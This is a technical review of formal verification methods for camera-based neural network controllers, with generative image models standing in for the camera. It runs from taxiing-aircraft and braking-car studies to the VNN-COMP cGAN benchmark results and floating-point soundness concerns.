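Katz and colleagues verified a network that steers a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. They recorded 10,000 views from a wing camera in a flight simulator, along 200 metres of one runway, and shrank each view to a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. The network uses such an image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

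Besides the true p and θ, the generator takes two latent numbers for whatever else affects the view, such as whether a painted dash of the centreline is visible. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN. Most verifiers at the time needed fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations, so the researchers distilled the GAN by training a simpler network to copy its images. This network has four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. Its training loss combined the pixel differences between the two networks' images with a small reward for images that the GAN's discriminator rated as realistic.

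They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, without copying. That version appeared to produce only views of the gaps between dashes, a common failure called mode collapse, so a proof over this generator would not cover any view of a dash.

The verification has three steps:

1. Divide the states, with p from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
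2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all latent values. DeepZ's zonotopes supply the bounds, and input splitting tightens them to within 0.0001 of the optimum.
3. Combine these angles with the extreme positions and headings in the cell to get a rectangle of possible next states. Every cell that overlaps the rectangle is a possible successor.

The result is a finite map of which cells can lead to which. To find the safe cells, the verifier marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centreline, where the runway ends. It then marks every cell that can lead to a marked one, and repeats this until no new marks appear. From any unmarked cell, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. If the heading error is reasonably small, every position on the runway is unmarked. The marked cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing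 outwards. The analysis is inconclusive there, although the aircraft probably does leave the runway.

The verifier can also follow the map forwards. Katz and colleagues started from all positions on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. The reachable set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. From then on, all its successors lie inside it, so the aircraft can never leave it, and a finite calculation covers unlimited time. Later papers give 20 or 22 seconds for the same method, so the figure probably depends on implementation details.

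### How much of the runway does the generator cover?

In early results, latent values near −1 and 1 often produced images with artefacts. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original latent square. Someone then has to check that this restriction did not also remove real views.

Their recall measure helps with this. Like Wong and Kolter's approximation error, it uses the distance from a real image to the closest generated one. For an image o recorded in state s, this distance is

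min over z of ‖o − G(z, s)‖₂.

A verifier can find this minimum by bounding and splitting, just as it finds the extreme steering angles. Recall is the share of real images whose distance is below a chosen limit. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. Spreading that distance evenly over all 128 pixels changes each by 0.088, or about 23 of 255 grey levels. The distilled copy scored better than the network with mode collapse, and cutting the latent range did not lower recall significantly.

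Even when recall is high, the controller may respond differently to a real image than to the generated image closest to it. Katz and colleagues also measured recall on the training images, which all come from one stretch of runway, so their figure doesn't measure recall for other runways or weather.

### Error within a step and between steps

Cai and colleagues showed that the method of Katz and colleagues loses information in two ways. Suppose a controller halves a position error x at every step by subtracting u = 0.5x, and consider a cell where x lies between 0.9 and 1. The next value of x must lie between 0.45 and 0.5. The method first bounds u between 0.45 and 0.5, then subtracts the highest u from the lowest x and the lowest u from the highest x, which gives a range from 0.4 to 0.55. This range is three times too wide because the method bounds x and u separately, although u depends on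 x. Cai and colleagues call this one-step error.

Rounding to whole cells loosens the bounds further. If cells are 0.1 wide, the range from 0.4 to 0.55 overlaps two of them, so the next step has to start from the range 0.4 to 0.6. This multi-step error recurs every time the verifier returns to the grid.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues add the vehicle's equations of motion to the composed network as a final layer. In the example, backward substitution then simplifies x − 0.5x to 0.5x and gives the exact range. To reduce multi-step error, they unroll the loop by chaining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one large network, and they round to cells only at the end. Each copy needs its own latent numbers because the surroundings can change between steps. The verifier must also check the intermediate steps, or it could miss an unsafe state that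 the vehicle enters only briefly.

On the taxiing aircraft, the extra layer failed at first. The steering equation contains a tangent, and α,β-CROWN's early bounds allowed angles at which the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues instead used nnenum to compute the exact outputs of the ReLU network as a set of linear pieces, and replaced the equations of motion with linear ones plus a bound on the error. The table shows how many cells the aircraft could reach, first from a single cell and then in the final unchanging set:

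| Method | After one step | After two steps | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Katz and colleagues) | 18 | 55 | 661 |
| One-step | 13 | 40 | 383 |
| Two-step | – | 25 | 240 |

The baseline's final set is 175% larger than that of the two-step method. All three methods prove that the aircraft settles near the centre, so the extra precision doesn't change the verdict here. It does on a harder version of the problem, with cells twice as wide in both directions, where only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But the two-step analysis took 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for the one-step analysis.

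### Braking before a collision

The second test was a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its generator, which later supplied a benchmark for the verification competition, turns the distance and four latent numbers into a 32 × 32 image. The controller estimates the distance from the image and combines it with the car's speed to choose a braking force. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. The table gives the number of cells they proved safe:

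| Controller | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 decisions per second | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
| Convolutional, 5 per second | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second. The table follows the main text.)

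At 20 decisions per second, simulations found an unsafe start in 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 unresolved even with three steps. The transformer's numbers were much higher, but it made 10 decisions per second, and the convolutional controller did equally well at that rate, so the difference does not mean that transformers are easier to verify.

The number of cells proved depends mostly on how much time passes before the verifier rounds to cells. When that time is a tenth of a second, the verifier proves 384 cells with two steps at 20 decisions per second and 390 with one step at 10. When it is a fifth of a second, the verifier proves 2,892 cells with two steps at 10 decisions per second and 2,859 with one step at 5.

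The size of the cells explains this. Each cell spans 0.3 metres per second of speed, so the car would have to brake at 6 m/s² to leave its row of cells in one step, a twentieth of a second. In the rounded analysis, a car that brakes more gently can keep its old speed while it moves one cell closer to the obstacle, and can repeat this until it crashes. Over three steps, braking at 2 m/s² is enough to leave the row. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the car's deceleration with the brakes off as 2.53 m/s², so three steps always move it to a slower row.

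### Four latent numbers that hardly vary

The braking result covers very little visual variety. Cai and colleagues limited each latent number to ±0.01 and never split these ranges. Their architecture table lists the latent numbers as draws from a standard normal distribution. If that is correct, all the latent numbers fall within these ranges in only about one of every 250 million random draws.

The proof is sound without splitting the latent ranges, and because they are so narrow, leaving them whole probably loosens the bounds very little. Splitting would also take much more computation, since three unrolled steps have twelve latent numbers and halving each range once would turn every problem into 4,096. But the proof covers little more than one image of the obstacle at each distance. It shows that the method can handle larger images and deeper networks than those in the taxiing study, which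 covered far more of its generator's range, but it doesn't show that the car brakes safely under varied conditions. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the problems that still need better scaling.

### Faster control is harder to verify

A controller that acts more often usually performs better, but the verifier then has more steps to analyse. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) could verify 90% of the cells for the taxiing aircraft at one decision per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred.

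They then analysed a controller that acts continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error margin, so that standard tools for differential equations could compute the aircraft's path. This raised the verified share to 84%. However, the result depends on the error margins being wide enough, which neural network verifiers could not determine for about 80% of the cells. A few of the other cells had counterexamples about 5% outside the margin. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but most of the margins remain unproved.

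### Checking one steering decision

SEVIN, the method in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), checks a single steering decision rather than repeated steps. It joins the decoder of a VAE to a driving controller, so the input is eight latent coordinates instead of 80 × 64 = 5,120 pixels. The VAE learns from images recorded in the driving simulator CARLA.

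SEVIN uses a polytope, a region with flat sides, instead of a latent box around one image. To build the region for left turns, it encodes many left-turn images as latent vectors, keeps those within two standard deviations of their mean, and takes the convex hull. It then enlarges the hull slightly to allow for unusual cases. The property to verify is that the controller steers left for every image decoded from this region. Other properties require the steering value to stay within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4.

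On ordinary images, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both controllers, a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet18, in less than a second each. Images with altered brightness or motion blur were then added, and the VAE was retrained on them. With brightness between 80% and 120% of normal, the smaller network failed one property. ResNet18 passed all five until the range reached 50% to 150%, where it failed two. Direct verification with limits on every pixel took three to five seconds per property.

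These proofs depend on the polytopes being good specifications, but a point between two encoded images isn't guaranteed to decode to a road that calls for the same turn. One formula defines the image sets by the controller's own output, although the text also describes actions recorded from the simulator's autopilot. If the controller's output determines which images count as left turns, the proof shows only that the controller is consistent between examples, not that it steers correctly. SEVIN also leaves out the car's motion, so it can't show whether a series of acceptable steering values keeps the car on the road.

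### Removing the latent numbers

Recent work replaces the GAN with a world model, a network that learns to predict what the camera records. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latent numbers harm verification. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how wide their ranges should be, and wide ranges produce images that the camera would never record.

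Their model has no latent numbers and generates exactly one 96 × 96 image for each state. Training gives extra weight to pixels that affect the controller's action, and penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. They compared this model with a conditional GAN on a braking car and three simple control games, using the same verifier. The new model gave bounds on each system's safety that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower, and images that were closer to the real ones.

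Part of this gain comes from verifying only one image per state instead of a set of images, which is easier. This simplification is justified in the games, where the state fully determines the image and latent numbers can only add variation that isn't real. On a real road, light and weather also change the image, and a proof that uses a model without latent numbers doesn't cover that variation.

Geng and colleagues also measured the sources of the excess width. On average, the image generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of it, depending on the system, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the smallest sets of starting states, the equations of motion caused more than half in three of the four systems. Composing the network with the equations of motion, as Cai and colleagues did, should therefore help most when these sets are small.

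### Latent numbers with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep latent numbers but tie them to measurable conditions. For a colour version of the braking system, their only latent number is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The decoder uses it to rescale and shift whole feature maps and colour channels, so it changes the appearance of the scene while the distance controls its geometry. A proof over this range covers every height of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead.

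Akinwande and colleagues first tested their verification procedure on the greyscale system with Cai and colleagues' original generator. It settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision from 3,464, and took 1,043 GPU-hours. Most of the progress came from working backwards. The procedure computes which states the car could reach after some steps and which states could still lead to a collision in the remaining time, then checks that the two sets do not overlap. This settled 3,774 cells, while unrolling settled only three. The researchers do not know why unrolling helped so little. One reason may be that their forward analysis does not round to the grid after every step, so it avoids much of the error that unrolling was meant to reduce. The greyscale test still used the old latent limits of ±0.01.

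On the colour system, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the other 1,825 cells. The model lets the sun's height change freely at every step, which makes the safety test stricter than necessary because the sun barely moves during a real stop.

They also replaced the original attention-based network that estimates distance with a convolutional one. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

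The new model's colour images scored 0.82 for structural similarity to unseen simulator frames, where 1 means identical. Cai and colleagues' colour generator scored 0.49. The comparison favours the new model because it trained on frames from the same set of simulated drives and received the correct sun height for each test frame, whereas the older generator's training data is unpublished.

### From generated images to a real camera

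All these proofs concern generated images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an assumption that would extend them to a real camera. For every state and every real environment, some latent vector must produce an image within a distance ε of the true one. If the verifier allows an error of ε around every generated image, the proof also covers the real images. The assumption resembles the recall measure of Katz and colleagues, but it needs a limit that holds for all real images, which no finite test set can establish. Allowing the error also brings back a pixel ball around each generated image, so a large ε would make the bounds loose.

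Ma and colleagues save work by not covering every starting state. They draw N starting states at random and verify each one for all latent values. If a share s passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error, the true share of safe starting states is at least

s − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

For example, if 950 of 1,000 starting states pass and δ is 0.05, at least 90.7% of starting states are safe. The guarantee is statistical over starting states but worst-case over the latent numbers.

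In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) avoid learned generators because these may miss images that the real system produces. They cut a scene into objects, move each one by a formula that depends on the state, and layer them into a picture. For a two-jointed arm, the upper part rotates about a fixed point and the lower part about the end of the upper one. Each pixel then has provable linear bounds in terms of the joint angles. This works for pendulums and jointed arms, whose pictures consist of a few rigid parts, but fog on a road has no such parts.

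## How do current verifiers perform on generator networks?

The braking car's generator also appears in the cGAN benchmark, which the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has used to test verifiers every year since 2023. In 2026, the two best tools each settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 tasks, finding 12 counterexamples and 8 proofs.

### The task

The generator takes a requested distance and four latent numbers and produces an image of another vehicle ahead. The discriminator takes the image and outputs a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance. The composed network is the generator followed by the discriminator.

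Each task restricts each of the five inputs to a small range. If the requested distance lies between d₀ − a and d₀ + a, the verifier must show that the estimate stays between d₀ − b and d₀ + b, where b is slightly larger than a. For example, if the requested distance is between 19.9 and 20.1 metres, the estimate might have to stay between 19.8 and 20.2 metres.

A violation can occur because the generator draws the vehicle at the wrong distance or because the discriminator misestimates the distance. A proof shows only that the two networks agree. The property doesn't cover the realism score, so it can hold even if the generator draws something that isn't a vehicle, as long as the discriminator outputs the right distance.

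Ladner and colleagues list eight networks in the 2026 version, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Some are convolutional and others are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to relate them. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The 21 tasks share a time budget of six hours, or about 17 minutes each on average. The benchmark was in the regular track, which contains benchmarks that at least half of the participating teams voted for.

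### Results in 2026

| Tool | Property holds | Property violated | Unsolved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The times for individual tasks indicate that Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN failed to settle different tasks, so together they settled all 21. Nine properties held and twelve did not.

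Finding a counterexample was much faster than proving a property. α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample in about half a second, but its proofs took from 6 seconds to more than 4 minutes. NeuralSAT's four proofs each took 2 to 13 minutes.

SobolBox has the most entries in the "holds" column, but none of them is a proof. It samples the input ranges and searches for the most extreme outputs. If those outputs stay within the limits, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". It reported "holds" for 11 tasks and was wrong about two of them.

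Agate's 18 wrong answers have a simpler cause. Its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

### Results in 2023

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* gives the results from the benchmark's first year, when no tool gave a wrong answer:

| Tool | Property holds | Property violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
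| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| NeuralSAT | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| NNV | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Marabou | 0 | 13 | 8 |

Tools found 13 violations in 2023 and 12 in 2026, so at least one task or verdict changed, which makes comparisons between the years rough. Still, the best tools had little room to improve after the first year. PyRAT was already fairly fast on a machine without a GPU, taking 11 to 72 seconds on four of the properties that held, while nnenum took 25 to 159 seconds.

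The biggest change is nnenum's fall from 17 settled tasks to one. Its 2026 team had rewritten how it handles convolutions to save memory, and added some support for residual connections. A software fault seems more likely than a weakness in the method, which had proved six properties in 2023.

### Which methods worked

The three leading tools all combine bounds that track shared inputs with some form of splitting. α,β-CROWN uses linear relaxation with tuned lines, and branches on curved functions with GenBaB. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that its team also improved the tool's input splitting in 2024. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotope and splits the input box on smaller problems. Input splitting suits this benchmark because it has only five inputs.

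Vibecheck, which came second overall in the competition, combines zonotopes, tuned ReLU slopes, exact solvers and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. One of them, Stanley Bak, also helped design the cGAN benchmark.

NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of cases leads to a dead end, it records the reason so that it can skip other combinations that would fail in the same way. It found all 12 counterexamples but proved only half as many properties as the leading verifiers. Its developers do not tune it for individual benchmarks, which may explain some of the gap.

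Some tools could not take part because they did not support certain layers. Bright handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and did not enter. Brix and colleagues report that NeVer2, a 2024 entrant, accepted only feed-forward ReLU networks. nnenum can pass sets through many linear layers but is built for ReLU networks, and attention normally includes softmax, a curved function that turns scores into weights. Agate could not process operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing. By contrast, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both list transformers as a supported architecture.

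CORA found seven valid counterexamples and NNV found eleven, but neither proved anything. Missing layer support can't fully explain the lack of proofs, because a tool has to be able to run a network to find valid counterexamples in it. CORA uses zonotopes and splits both inputs and neurons, so having the right kind of method does not guarantee a proof on these networks. CORA's developers had not entered it for this benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and they may still be adapting it.

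### Two easier generator benchmarks

The 2026 competition also included two benchmarks with smaller generators. The first joins Wu and colleagues' shear generator to a digit classifier. Six tools settled all 72 tasks, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8.

The second benchmark, LinearizeNN, joins the taxiing aircraft's generator to its controller and checks whether the output stays within a margin of a linear formula. Nine tools each settled all 60 tasks, and the property held in 59 of them. One of the nine, SobolBox, again gave its answers without proving them. In 2024, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could not check about 80% of such margins, so the new results look like progress, though the benchmark may contain an easier selection.

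SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows how much splitting matters. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 53 of the 64 shear properties but only 14 of the 59 aircraft properties. The aircraft tasks let both latent numbers range from −0.8 to 0.8, and these wide ranges may be why a single set of bounds was usually too loose. SuperSimple has no results for cGAN, so we can't tell how many of the cGAN proofs needed splitting.

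Agate, which combines interval bound propagation with input splitting, proved 85 properties of the small ACAS Xu networks but none on the three generator benchmarks. The bug in its counterexamples would not explain the missing proofs. These results are some evidence that intervals work poorly on generators, as expected, but Agate is an early implementation and may have failed for other reasons.

### What the scores leave out

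A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the totals so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. NNV therefore scored 55 on cGAN in 2026, and Marabou scored 61.9 in 2023, without either tool proving anything. These scores are a poor guide for someone who needs guarantees. The number of proofs is more useful, and no sound tool proved more than eight properties in either year.

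Those proofs probably cover very little variation. The competition's description says only that the latent ranges are small, but if they are as narrow as in Cai and colleagues' braking study, the scene barely changes within a task.

The images are also small. Current image generators commonly produce pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, 256 times as many as the larger cGAN images have. Those generators also draw many kinds of object, while this one draws one vehicle on a road. The totals combine convolutional networks with transformers and small images with large ones, so eight proofs out of nine does not mean that verifiers can handle every architecture in the benchmark equally well.

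Nobody independently checks the proofs either. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when a tool wrongly claims that a property holds, they detect the error only if another tool finds a counterexample. They caught SobolBox's two errors this way. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the 2026 regular track, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

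### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Checking a counterexample by running the network on it can give different results on different processors. Computers round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations, and different processors may add the same terms in different orders. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1 in exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, representable numbers of this size are 8 apart, so adding the 1 first has no effect and the answer is 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

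Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs in the 2025 competition violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for numerical error and one with a small tolerance. The rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place, held by NNV and nnenum.

If the checker has a tolerance and accepts points slightly outside the stated limits, it tests a looser property than the original. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another receives credit for a counterexample to the looser one.

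Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie exactly within its stated ranges. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and always on a CPU. Suppose the property is violated when the estimated distance is at least 20.2:

- If the reference run gives 20.20001, the counterexample is correct and overrides any rival claim that the property holds.
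- If it gives 20.19995, the output misses the limit by less than 0.0001. The tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against a rival's proof.
- If it gives 20.1995, the miss is too large and the answer is wrong.

Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers and both receive full points, but the scoring no longer counts a valid proof as an error because of a near-miss counterexample. The reference run uses the CPU of the machine type each team chose, so two teams' counterexamples may run on different processors.

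### Proofs about exact and rounded arithmetic

A proof about exact arithmetic can also cover the rounded program if it leaves enough room for rounding. Let R(z) be the distance between the output and the nearest forbidden value in exact arithmetic, and F(z) the same distance as the program computes it. If a verifier proves that R(z) is at least m over the whole box, and rounding never changes the result by more than e, then

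F(z) ≥ m − e.

The proof carries over to the program if m is greater than e. However, a verifier normally stops as soon as it has shown that m is positive, which may not be enough to cover rounding. A user who knows e can ask for a proof with limits tighter by slightly more than e. Finding a guaranteed value of e is harder, because e has to cover the rounding in every layer and every order of operations the hardware may use.

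The verifier also computes its bounds in rounded arithmetic, which is a separate source of error. A lower bound that should be −0.0000001 may come out as +0.0000001, and the verifier would then report a proof that does not hold even for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic. A tool can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. α,β-CROWN allows 64-bit numbers, which make such errors much smaller but do not rule them out.

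PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when run on a CPU. In 2023 they entered it on a machine without a GPU, so the guarantee should cover its eight cGAN proofs that year. In 2026 they chose a machine with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results. The competition runs the actual program only on inputs that tools submit as counterexamples, so a rounding failure elsewhere in a box would go unnoticed.
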